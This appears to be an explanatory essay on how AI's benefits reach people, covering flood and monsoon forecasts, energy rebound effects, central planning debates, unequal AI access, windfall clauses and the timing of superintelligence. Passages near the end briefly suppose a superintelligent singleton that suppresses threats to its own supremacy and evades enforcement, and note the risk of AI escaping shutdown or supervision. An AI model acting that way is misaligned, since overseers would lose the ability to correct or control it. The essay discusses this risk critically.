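A flood warning can help even people with no money to invest, since the right response may be to move their family and animals uphill. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) tested Google's AI model on rivers without measuring stations. The model's five-day forecasts of extreme floods were about as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates.

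Jagnani and Pande (2024) studied the effects of such warnings in the Indian state of Bihar. According to the Innovation Commission's summary, warnings two to four days ahead left households better prepared and in better health, and cut their medical costs by 30%. This evidence comes closer to measuring an improvement in people's lives than most of the evidence on monsoon forecasts. The improvement is not all due to AI, though. In Bangladesh, forecasts of up to ten days were already helping people evacuate in time before 2010, so much of the benefit may come from having any reliable warning.

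Forecasts can also save water. In a trial in Pakistan, farmers who received them were less likely to irrigate when heavy rain was on the way, or to spray pesticides that the rain would have washed off. Farmers who received no forecasts also adjusted their behaviour if many of their neighbours had them, because people talked about the weather. Counting only the recipients would leave out these farmers, who benefited indirectly.

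A forecast helps farmers less where there is little irrigation, because someone without a well may know that a dry spell is coming and still lose the crop. The 2026 monsoon was late and the June rain was erratic, which left small farmers less time to sow. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) identifies weak local advice and limited irrigation as further threats to their crops.

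### Electricity saved and electricity used

AI can also cut energy waste in buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes experiments in which software from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind controlled the cooling systems at two working sites. It cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. However, the companies evaluated their own product, and they tested it at only two sites.

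AI also uses electricity. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 TWh by 2030. AI accounts for only part of data centres' use, and Cuéllar and colleagues estimated that it used under 0.25% of the world's electricity in 2024. But that estimate predates much of the recent data-centre construction, and AI accounts for a large part of the expected growth.

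The savings might not cover that growth. Air conditioners and fans use roughly 2,000 TWh a year worldwide. If AI cut that by 10%, it would save about 200 TWh a year, compared with the extra 530 TWh that the IEA expected data centres to need by 2030. AI could also save energy elsewhere, for instance in factories and transport, but good results in a few buildings don't show that it will save as much electricity as it uses.

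Savings can also disappear because people use more of whatever has become cheaper, which economists call the *rebound effect*. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, since steam power became worth using for many more jobs. Suppose a machine becomes *k* times as efficient and the price of what it does falls in proportion. Then

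*new energy use / old energy use = k^(ε − 1)*

Here *ε* (epsilon) is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency doubles, energy use falls by 29% when *ε* is 0.5 and rises by 41% when *ε* is 1.5.

Cuéllar and colleagues describe the same pattern in jobs. Programmers became vastly more productive after 1970, yet the United States had 11 times as many in 2020, because people wanted so much more software. American farms also became far more productive, but people can eat only so much, and the number of farm jobs fell by three quarters between 1940 and 2020. Demand for AI has so far looked more like demand for software. Every few years, chips can do much more computing with the same amount of electricity, yet data centres' total electricity use keeps growing. It would probably have grown somewhat even if chips had not improved.

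The rebound effect can defeat attempts to save water. Pfeiffer and Lin (2014) found in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?* that Kansas farmers who switched to more efficient sprinklers, often with public subsidies, pumped more groundwater afterwards, partly because they grew crops that needed more water. The switch benefited the farmers but did not conserve the aquifer. The Pakistani farmers who skipped an irrigation may likewise have left water for a neighbour to use. To leave more water in the ground, somebody has to limit total pumping or charge for the water, and using AI to make each farm more efficient does not settle who that should be.

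### Whether a computer could replace the market

Economists argued for much of the 20th century about whether a central planner could make these decisions for a whole economy. Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among people who know only their own circumstances, such as a shipper who has noticed half-empty vessels. He thought no office could collect it all in time, but prices could pass on the parts that other people need. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less even if they don't know about the closure.

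Oskar Lange, a socialist economist, suggested in the 1930s that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that a computer could solve the equations for those prices in less than a second, and he compared the market to a calculating device from before the electronic age. He admitted that some problems would be too complex for any computer. But he thought computers would be especially useful for planning investment over decades, where current prices are a poor guide.

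Lange was largely right about the arithmetic. Solving *n* equations with *n* unknowns by the standard method takes about ⅔ × *n*³ steps. One of today's fastest supercomputers, at a billion billion steps a second, would need about 11 minutes to do this for an economy with ten million products. A plan also has to account for location, since a tonne of wheat in one port is no use to a mill in another. With 1,000 places there would be 1,000 times as many unknowns and a billion times as many steps, and the same computer would need about 21,000 years. But most products depend on only a few others, so planners can simplify the problem enormously. More computing power and better methods will continue to shorten the calculation.

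Computing helps less with collecting the data. Satellites, electricity meters and soil sensors can now record much that Hayek's planner could never have known. But the 2025 monsoon programme, with access to some of the best weather models in the world, still did not tell farmers when to plant. Aitken and colleagues thought that central authorities might be unable to prescribe the best decision for each farmer. If there is a 30% chance that the first rains will give way to a dry spell, it may be reasonable for a farmer with a job in town to plant at once and for a neighbour whose family would go hungry without the crop to wait. The ministry therefore sent farmers the probabilities and let them decide.

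Future AI might have much more data about each farm. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case for decentralized decisions in two ways. It can turn knowledge that used to stay in people's heads into data that a company can own and move, and it can process far more data than any human manager. A person who knows things nobody else can use has good reason to own the business and make its decisions. Once AI has recorded that knowledge, central ownership becomes more efficient, and power may become more centralized too.

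The argument for central management is serious, and it does not depend on superintelligence. A company that leases tractors to thousands of farms might learn more about their soil than the farmers do. But a farmer with a good AI adviser can also use satellite data and market forecasts that once only a large company could afford. AI makes central management easier, but that does not mean central management would work better than well-informed local management. Much also depends on who owns the data.

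### Honest reports and agreed goals

A central AI would still depend on people for facts that sensors cannot detect, and those people would often have a reason to lie. Soviet factory managers hid how much they could produce because planners raised the next year's target after a good year. Faster computers would not have fixed the resulting plans, because the information behind them was false.

Suppose a canal can supply one more field, and the water is worth $60 to Amina and $40 to Bilal. If a planner gives it to whoever reports the greater need, both will exaggerate. The economist William Vickrey described a rule that removes this temptation, in which the highest bidder gets the water and pays the second-highest bid. Bilal could win only by bidding more than $60, and would then pay $60 for water worth $40 to him. He and Amina both do best by bidding what the water is worth to them, but the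 planner has to bring back a price to get these honest reports.

Electricity grids already combine central computing with prices. Supply has to match demand from second to second, so one operator has to coordinate it. In much of the United States, a regional operator calculates every five minutes which power stations can meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. The calculation depends on offers from the companies that own the stations, and those companies can cheat. During California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001, some held back power to push prices up. The remedy was better rules and closer supervision, which more computing can support but not replace.

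Even with perfect information, a central AI would need a goal. If a river does not have enough water for rice fields, a growing city and a wetland, the AI could calculate what each would lose under every possible division, but those figures would not determine how much a wetland is worth compared with a harvest. People disagree about that, and the AI would have to act on somebody's judgment.

Markets don't settle the goal fairly either. They respond to what people can pay, and a hungry person without money has no effect on the price of food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943 happened mainly because rural labourers could no longer afford food, and that the harvest alone did not explain it. A planner who cared about hunger might have done better than that market. Markets also handle weather forecasts poorly. A forecast costs almost nothing to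 share with one more person, but private firms struggle to sell forecasts because farmers pass them on for free. The Innovation Commission therefore recommends that governments and charities pay for forecasts and give them away. In Odisha, the yearly cost of a state advice service fell from $0.76 to less than $0.20 per farmer as the service grew from 1.4 million farmers to 5 million.

It may therefore be best to centralise some tasks and not others. One public body can produce a forecast for everybody, while each farmer decides what to plant. A grid operator can balance supply and demand without deciding who may own a power station. Neither needs authority over the rest of the economy, so their success is little evidence in favour of one dominant system.

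### Rules made by the users

The debate between Hayek and Lange leaves out a third possibility, that the people who share a resource manage it together. Users of shared water or pasture can end up racing to take too much, and many economists once thought that only a government or private ownership could prevent this. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collects cases in which users prevented it themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. Neighbours could easily count each other's cows, so the rule did not depend on people reporting their needs honestly.

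Ostrom found that lasting arrangements had several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help change them. Users, or people who answered to them, watched for cheating, and a first offence brought only a small penalty. Higher authorities left the users free to organise. These features help with the two problems that computing leaves unsolved, because it is harder to lie when users can watch one another, and users who help make the rules can argue about what they are for.

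Ostrom described some fisheries and irrigation schemes where self-management failed, and her successful cases mostly involved small, stable communities that shared a single resource. A river that crosses four countries has too many users for them to know one another. She proposed building larger organisations out of smaller ones, with each level handling what the level below could not. AI could help by measuring flows and publishing the results, which would make it easier to spot cheating by strangers.

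Elinor Ostrom's research on irrigation in Nepal suggests what could go wrong if outsiders improved a system for its users. She and her colleagues found that canals run by farmers often got water to the far end more reliably than canals run by government agencies, even though the agencies had better equipment. The farmers had chosen which canals to run themselves, so the comparison was not a fair test. But the researchers also noticed that farmers near the river had to share water because they needed the labour of those downstream to rebuild simple dams of stones and branches, which often washed away. A permanent concrete dam needed far fewer repairs, so farmers upstream no longer needed that help and could take as much water as they wanted.

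## Who gets access to AI and its income

Most people don't build the best AI models or own the companies that do. Their access to AI and their share of its income therefore depend on what companies sell, what governments provide and what courts will enforce.

Having many developers doesn't by itself spread the benefits. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, yet only 33% of its working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That put it 21st in the world, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. The United Arab Emirates came first with 73%.

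Competing companies may also all ignore the same people. Suppose 50 million small farmers would each pay $2 a year for an AI adviser that answers spoken questions in their own language. They would pay $100 million in total, so if the service costs $120 million a year to run, no company can profit from it, however many compete. The farmers might still gain more from it than richer customers would from a profitable product, because the same amount of money helps poorer people more. *AI Benefits Post 1* adds that companies tend to neglect work whose benefits they cannot charge for, such as using AI to limit climate change. Competition would help the farmers if it drove the running cost below $100 million, but it can widen access only to people who can pay enough to cover the cost.

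### Who uses AI and who has the computers

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in each period. The latest figures, for April to June 2026, come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), and the earlier ones come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). "Global North" refers roughly to the world's richer countries and "Global South" to the poorer ones.

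| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes a widening gap in AI use between the Global North and South, which is true in percentage points. In relative terms, the gap has barely changed, and although use grew slightly faster in the South in the latest quarter, the South isn't meaningfully catching up.

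These estimates are rough. The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that they rely mainly on Windows computers and Microsoft products and only partly cover Apple devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that some countries are given a regional average. Both problems probably matter most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

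Internet access accounts for much of the gap. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Among people online, roughly 31% in the North and 23% in the South used AI in early 2026. Skills also matter, and *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025) reports that fewer than one in five rural residents of Asia and the Pacific can use basic spreadsheet functions. Language is another barrier, though it is shrinking. Microsoft partly credits better Japanese-language models for growth in Japan, where the share of people using AI rose by about a third in less than a year. Companies have a stronger reason to improve their models in Japanese than in languages whose speakers have little money.

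*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report by the UN Development Programme, finds that two in three people use AI in some rich economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. It also finds that nearly 70% of AI users live in developing countries, which is possible because most of the world's people live there. A company could therefore truthfully say that most of its users live in poorer countries even if it reached only a small share of the people there.

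Anthropic's Economic Index measures how heavily people use one product, Claude. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use is proportional to population. In June 2026, Australia scored 6.40, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Claude use per working-age person was therefore about 46 times as high in Australia as in Haiti.

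Use can also be very uneven within a country. The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026) reports that India is Claude's second-largest market but ranks 101st of 116 countries in use per working-age person. Three states and Delhi account for over half of the country's use, and 45% of the tasks are typical of software jobs. Women in South Asia can be up to 40% less likely than men to own a smartphone, according to UNDP.

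Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person tended to have 0.7% higher Claude use per person. At that rate, people in a country twice as rich would use it about 62% more. However, Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relationship did not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world lives. Income may therefore predict the difference in use between the richest and poorest countries but explain little of the variation among those in between.

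AI computing power is far more concentrated than AI use. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the dataset's computing power, up from 40% in 2019. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. People can use a model without having a data centre nearby, but a country without its own AI supercomputers depends on foreign companies for access, and most of the profit goes abroad.

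### Why equal access can give unequal gains

Giving everyone the same AI might help some people more than others, or even harm some. In 2023 Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI business adviser with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, as they report in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-4 for advice through WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. After five months, the adviser had no average effect on revenue or profits.

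That average combined two opposite effects. Among entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing well before the trial, those with the AI did about 15–20% better than those without it, depending on the version of the paper. Among those whose businesses had been doing badly, the ones with the AI did about 8–10% worse. If the stronger businesses had earned twice as much as the weaker ones before the trial, a 15% gain and an 8% loss would widen that gap to 2.5 times as much.

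The weaker entrepreneurs also had access and asked for advice. The first version of the paper suggested that they had asked about harder problems, while later analysis put more weight on which suggestions people chose and how they carried them out. A struggling shopkeeper who follows generic advice to cut prices and advertise may lose money on both. These explanations are tentative, and dividing 640 businesses into smaller groups makes the estimates imprecise. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the effects may now be larger or smaller.

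Later studies don't agree on who gains most. In the Nigerian tutoring trial, pupils with better marks gained more. But in three randomised trials with 4,867 software developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) found that those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and that less experienced developers gained most. The kind of work may explain the difference. A programmer gets a defined task, and tests and colleagues catch many bad suggestions, whereas a shopkeeper has to decide what the problem is and bears the loss from a mistake. Even when AI helps junior staff most, their employer may keep the extra income.

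Comin and Mestieri (2018), cited by Schellekens, found that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner after rich ones, but the gap in how intensively people used them grew. Gains from AI also depend on the type of work. Schellekens gives expected productivity gains of 3–5% in finance and under 1% in farming, so a country where most people farm would gain less than one where most people work in finance, even if both had the same models.

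AI could also lower some people's incomes. Schellekens warns that poorer countries may lose jobs without having the money to retrain people. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's economists modelled the American economy of 2030. In their fastest-growth cases, society is far richer but knowledge workers have lower wages and fewer job prospects. Even if those workers all had excellent AI, they might still need a share of other people's income.

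### Ways to share access and income

Proposals for sharing differ most in what recipients can do if the payments or services stop.

| Method | Who pays | Who receives | What recipients can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Customers, with investors covering any losses | Anyone who can get online and pay | A contract, until it ends |
| Open weights | The developer | Anyone with suitable hardware | The licence for copies they already have |
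| Public computing | Taxpayers | Researchers and firms that win a place | Usually only their current allocation |
| Tax and dividend | Companies | Residents of the taxing country | Whatever the law currently promises |
| Ownership stake | Other shareholders, who own less | People chosen by the fund or charity that owns the stake | Often nothing, though the owner has a shareholder's rights |
| Transfers between countries | Taxpayers and donors in richer countries | Governments, charities or people in poorer ones | Very little |
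| Windfall clause | A company with enormous profits | Whoever the agreement names | A contract, if the company signed a binding one |

Falling prices have done the most so far to widen access to AI. Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the price of answers as good as GPT-3.5's fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in under two years. The newest models still cost much more, so poorer users often get older or weaker ones. Some free access is also temporary. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, with no right to a second free year.

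Access to open weights is harder to take away, because a developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Heute reports Microsoft's view that such models can lower barriers to access, since organisations can adapt them to a particular language or need. Somebody still has to pay for the computers that run the models, and the developer cannot withdraw a model that people misuse.

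**Public computing.** Governments can buy computing power and give or rent it to people who cannot afford commercial prices. The United States started a pilot programme for researchers in January 2024, and India has assembled about 38,000 AI chips that start-ups and researchers can rent for less than a dollar an hour each. Such programmes could support products that large companies overlook, such as tools in minor languages. They are small compared with the largest private data centres, which have several hundred thousand chips each. Other people benefit only if those who get access make something useful with it.

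**Taxes and dividends.** A government could tax AI profits and pay every resident an equal dividend. Alaska has paid its residents a similar dividend since 1982, using investment income from a state fund built on oil revenue. But AI profits are concentrated in a few countries. A 20% tax on $1 trillion of American AI profits would raise $200 billion, or about $590 per person if shared among Americans and $24 if shared among everyone in the world.

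Other governments can tax the sales or profits that American companies make in those governments' countries, but the United States can retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and a poor country has less power to resist than Canada. In January 2026, more than 140 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from two main rules of the global minimum tax on companies.

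**Ownership stakes.** A public fund or charity could own part of an AI company and spend its share of the gains. Norway's oil fund already owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in the big chip and cloud companies that required no special promise from them. Most poor countries have no such fund and little money to start one, and AI shares are expensive.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth some $130 billion at the time, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation has promised at least $1 billion in grants over a year, a minimum that is less than 1% of the stake's value. Keeping the shares may be sensible while they are rising in value, but nobody outside the foundation can decide who benefits or make it sell.

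OpenAI's restructuring gave its charity a 26% stake in place of a cap on investors' profits, under which the charity would have received everything above a fixed limit. Suppose OpenAI's owners made $10 trillion and the caps added up to $1 trillion. The charity would have received $9 trillion under the old rule, but would receive $2.6 trillion from its stake. If the owners made $1 trillion, the charity might have received nothing under the cap, but would receive $260 billion from its stake. The restructuring therefore gives the charity more if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but less in the case people worry about most, where its profits are extraordinary.

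**Transfers between countries.** Foreign aid and direct cash payments could send AI income to places that cannot tax it. In 1970 rich countries set a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and only four met it in 2024. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries build skills, data and affordable computing for AI, but he could not require contributions. Even if fully funded, it would amount to less than 50 cents for each person in the developing world, so it would mostly help people use AI and do little to share its income.

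### What a windfall clause would pay

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company might sign because it doesn't expect to earn that much, which keeps the expected cost low, and because it would gain goodwill now. The rates rise in brackets, as with income tax. The brackets are set as shares of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world gets richer.

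Suppose that world output is $120 trillion, which is roughly its current level, and that one company makes an annual profit of $3 trillion. The paper's illustrative brackets would give this result:

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
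| 1% to 10% | Remaining $1,800 billion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | $0 |

The company would pay $370.8 billion, or about 12% of its profit. Split equally among everyone on Earth, that would be about $45 each that year, which is little in a rich country but could matter a great deal to someone living on $2 a day. A company with a profit of $132 billion, about what Google's parent Alphabet made in 2025, would owe only $120 million. The clause is meant for a future with extraordinary profits and would do very little to share today's.

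O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law would allow directors to sign such a contract and courts to enforce it. The contract would need careful wording, because a company could reduce its reported profit by spending everything on expansion or by moving income to a related business that had not signed. A more serious problem is that the clause would require the largest payments when the company had become so rich and powerful that it might be able to ignore a court. A rival that never signed would owe nothing. As of October 2026, no leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the closest equivalent, but the company replaced it before it led to any payments.

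### Whether a granted benefit is secure

That history supports a general objection to sharing income without sharing power. Whoever grants a benefit can take it away, and people who depend on it may have to obey to keep it. In July 2025 the United States closed its foreign aid agency. People in other countries who had relied on its clinics and food programmes had no vote in the decision and no court that could restore them. A single controller of AI could likewise cut off everyone's income, after AI had removed the jobs they might have gone back to.

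The reply is that people already rely on many payments from organisations they don't control. Someone who owns one share of a large company has practically no influence over it, but the company cannot pay a dividend to other holders of the same shares and leave that person out. Courts protect pensions, bonds and supply contracts in similar ways. Microsoft cut off the Indian refiner Nayara Energy in July 2025, apparently because of European sanctions. Nayara had no control over Microsoft, but it went to court over its contract, and Microsoft restored the service within days.

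This reply works only when the payer cannot overrule the court. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped paying many of his creditors. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that lenders began to trust the Crown after the revolution of 1688 gave Parliament more power over it. Government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years. Other historians point out that interest rates stayed high for decades, so lenders may have been slower to trust the Crown than the paper suggests. Still, lenders needed somebody with enough power to make the king pay, not an equal say for each of them in running England.

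Voting rights don't guarantee a payment either. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend to about half what the usual formula would have paid. The state's supreme court ruled that he could, because the constitution protected the fund's savings but not the dividend. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full payments, but legislators still paid less. Even so, Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982, because voters have enough power that no politician has dared to abolish it.

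Having several independent payers also makes income safer. Suppose you receive $1,000 a year from one payer, with a 5% chance each year that the payments stop for good. The chance of losing everything within ten years is about 40%. If ten payers each gave you $100, each with the same 5% risk and independent of the others, that chance would fall to about one in 9,000, while your average income would be the same. A financial crash or a change in the law could stop all ten at once, so the real advantage would be smaller. Still, the added safety is a reason to prefer dispersed control even if a single controller would be just as generous.

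A promise to pay people would be hardest to enforce against a singleton, because by definition it can prevent threats to its own supremacy. If it were a constitutional democracy, independent judges might still enforce people's claims against it. If it were one company or one ruler with an obedient army of machines, nobody could make it pay what it had promised, even under a contract.

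## Whether superintelligence should come before direct help

Some supporters of superintelligence think that tutoring programmes, monsoon forecasts and schemes for sharing access are a distraction, because a superintelligence could cure, feed and enrich more people than all of today's projects together. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a 2025 collection on AI ethics, gives examples of this optimism. Sam Altman has predicted that AI will fix the climate and discover all of physics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wants to commit fully to AI data centres because he thinks the world will miss its climate goals anyway.

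The argument needs five premises:

1. A superintelligence would help people far more than today's projects can.
2. It would arrive in time for the people those projects are meant to help.
3. Moving money and talent out of the projects would bring it noticeably sooner.
4. Hurrying would not add enough risk to cancel the gain.
5. Whoever controlled it would let people have the benefits.

### The case for people alive now

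In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes a careful case for building superintelligence quickly. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. His reason is that everyone now alive will die without superintelligence. He counts only the interests of existing people.

In his simplest case, people have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that ended ageing would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody at once, building it now raises life expectancy compared with never building it when

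*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

Average life expectancy rises for any risk below about 97%, but a higher life expectancy doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable. The limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 33% if superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 1,400. It would be about 44% if people had the full 1,400 years but cared 3% less about each successive year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate. He points out that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately.

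The average also does not show who gains. If only one person in ten received the treatment, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but the other nine would face the risk without benefiting.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Rearranging his solution gives the level of risk at which existing people should stop waiting:

*risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)*

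Here *m₀* is the share of people who die each year before superintelligence, *m₁* is the share who die each year after it, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

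Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. In the second row, people stop waiting when the risk falls to 19%, because another year would reduce it by about two percentage points but 2.5% of people would die during that year. Most of those people would have survived the launch.

However, this model overstates the harm of a short wait. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year from the start, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom mentions are only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Most people alive now are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, and risk falling by 10% a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. That threshold would rise gradually as today's population aged.

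People would also disagree about when to launch. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose.

His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI, then perhaps pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers can learn most about a system's safety when they can test the real system. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

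### When future people count

More than 20 years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had argued for putting safety first. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about ten trillion stars and that each could support some ten billion people. Every second of delay in settling it would therefore prevent more than ten trillion potential lives.

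That is a weaker reason to hurry than it looks, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use these stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of the total, as much as raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should put all their efforts into reducing the risk of extinction and similar disasters.

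A choice can therefore look right for people alive now but wrong for those who come later. Suppose that a ten-year wait would cut the risk from 20% to 15%, and that about 8% of people now alive would die in the meantime. Without the wait, 80% of people now alive can expect to benefit from superintelligence, compared with about 78% (92% × 85%) if everyone waits. For future generations, waiting raises the chance of a long future from 80% to 85% and shortens that future by ten years out of a billion.

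Bostrom's advice differs because he counts different people in each paper, so he need not have changed his mind. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) already said that someone concerned only with existing people should put more weight on speed, and the 2026 paper leaves future generations for later work. Neither paper makes a case for today's projects, since someone who accepted the 2003 argument would move money from clinics to preventing extinction.

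Even someone who cares about future people has a reason not to delay superintelligence forever, because a war or an engineered disease might end civilisation first. If such dangers carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safety work cut the risk from AI by 10% a year, the best time to launch would be when the AI risk reached about 0.9%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised at how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

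### Seeking the benefits without the full risk

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, thinks people can get most of the benefits of superintelligence without building an unlimited one. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes AI that is extremely capable but built for particular problems, with limits on how far it can act on its own. He expects a "medical superintelligence" within a few years and cheap, abundant renewable energy before 2040. He thinks a series of specialised systems would be easier to control than one system that keeps improving itself.

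His main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. He reports that it solved 85% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. But the doctors in that test had to work without colleagues or textbooks. The Nairobi trial also showed that a correct answer may do little for a patient.

Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability (Albergotti, *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, 2025). But the same announcement launched a team to build superintelligence. Microsoft's previous deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI (Axios, *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). Suleyman's plans also include a very general product, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and cope with daily life.

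The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023), who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a stricter limit in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants people to build *tool AI*, which remains under human control, instead of AGI and superintelligence. He considers AI most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. A tool may have one of these properties, or two if people take more care with it. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow, while a small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous.

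Aguirre wants people to make the important decisions. If a system acts alone, he wants its makers to state the probability that it will exceed its limits and give good reasons to believe that number. One way to support the number is to prove mathematically that, for example, people can always switch the system off. Such proofs currently work only for simple properties of quite short programs, so his standard would rule out much autonomous AI for now.

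In the "Engineering the future" chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, which he considers a real drawback. But he argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until they know how to build AGI safely. That is roughly true if the wait is ten years, since about 92% of people now alive would survive it, but false if it is 50 years, since most people now over 40 would be dead.

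A common reply to both proposals is that many specialised tools already run on general models. MAI-DxO directs general-purpose language models and scored 85% using OpenAI's o3. Penda's clinical assistant and the Nigerian tutor also ran on general models, so a ban on general AI would have prevented both. However, breast-screening software, AI weather models and AlphaFold are specialised systems, and none of the tools in either group needed a superintelligence. The reply is therefore a problem for anyone who expects narrow AI to do everything, but less of one for Aguirre, who allows general systems that are not superhuman or highly autonomous.

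An AI system built as a tool can also lose its human supervision. Aguirre would combine several limited systems under human supervision to do work that none could do alone, but a company in a hurry could remove the supervisors if they slowed the work down. Suleyman acknowledges a similar problem, which is that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster than the kind he proposes. Both proposals therefore depend on companies and governments agreeing to limits and enforcing them.

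### How much intelligence would solve

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* questions whether superintelligence would bring the promised benefits. Poverty and climate change are partly coordination failures, and a cleverer plan is little use if people and governments have no interest in following it. A solution that is effective, affordable and morally acceptable to everyone may not exist.

Technology can change people's incentives. Governments that refuse to pay more for clean power will buy it if it becomes cheaper than coal. But some disputes, such as who should own a piece of land, would remain no matter how cheap everything became. A superintelligence could end those disputes by forcing everyone to comply, but it would then be ruling them.

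The chapter also argues that a superintelligence able to solve these problems is unlikely to be built soon. This argument has held up less well, because it relies heavily on the flaws of systems from 2024 and earlier, and AI has improved greatly since then.

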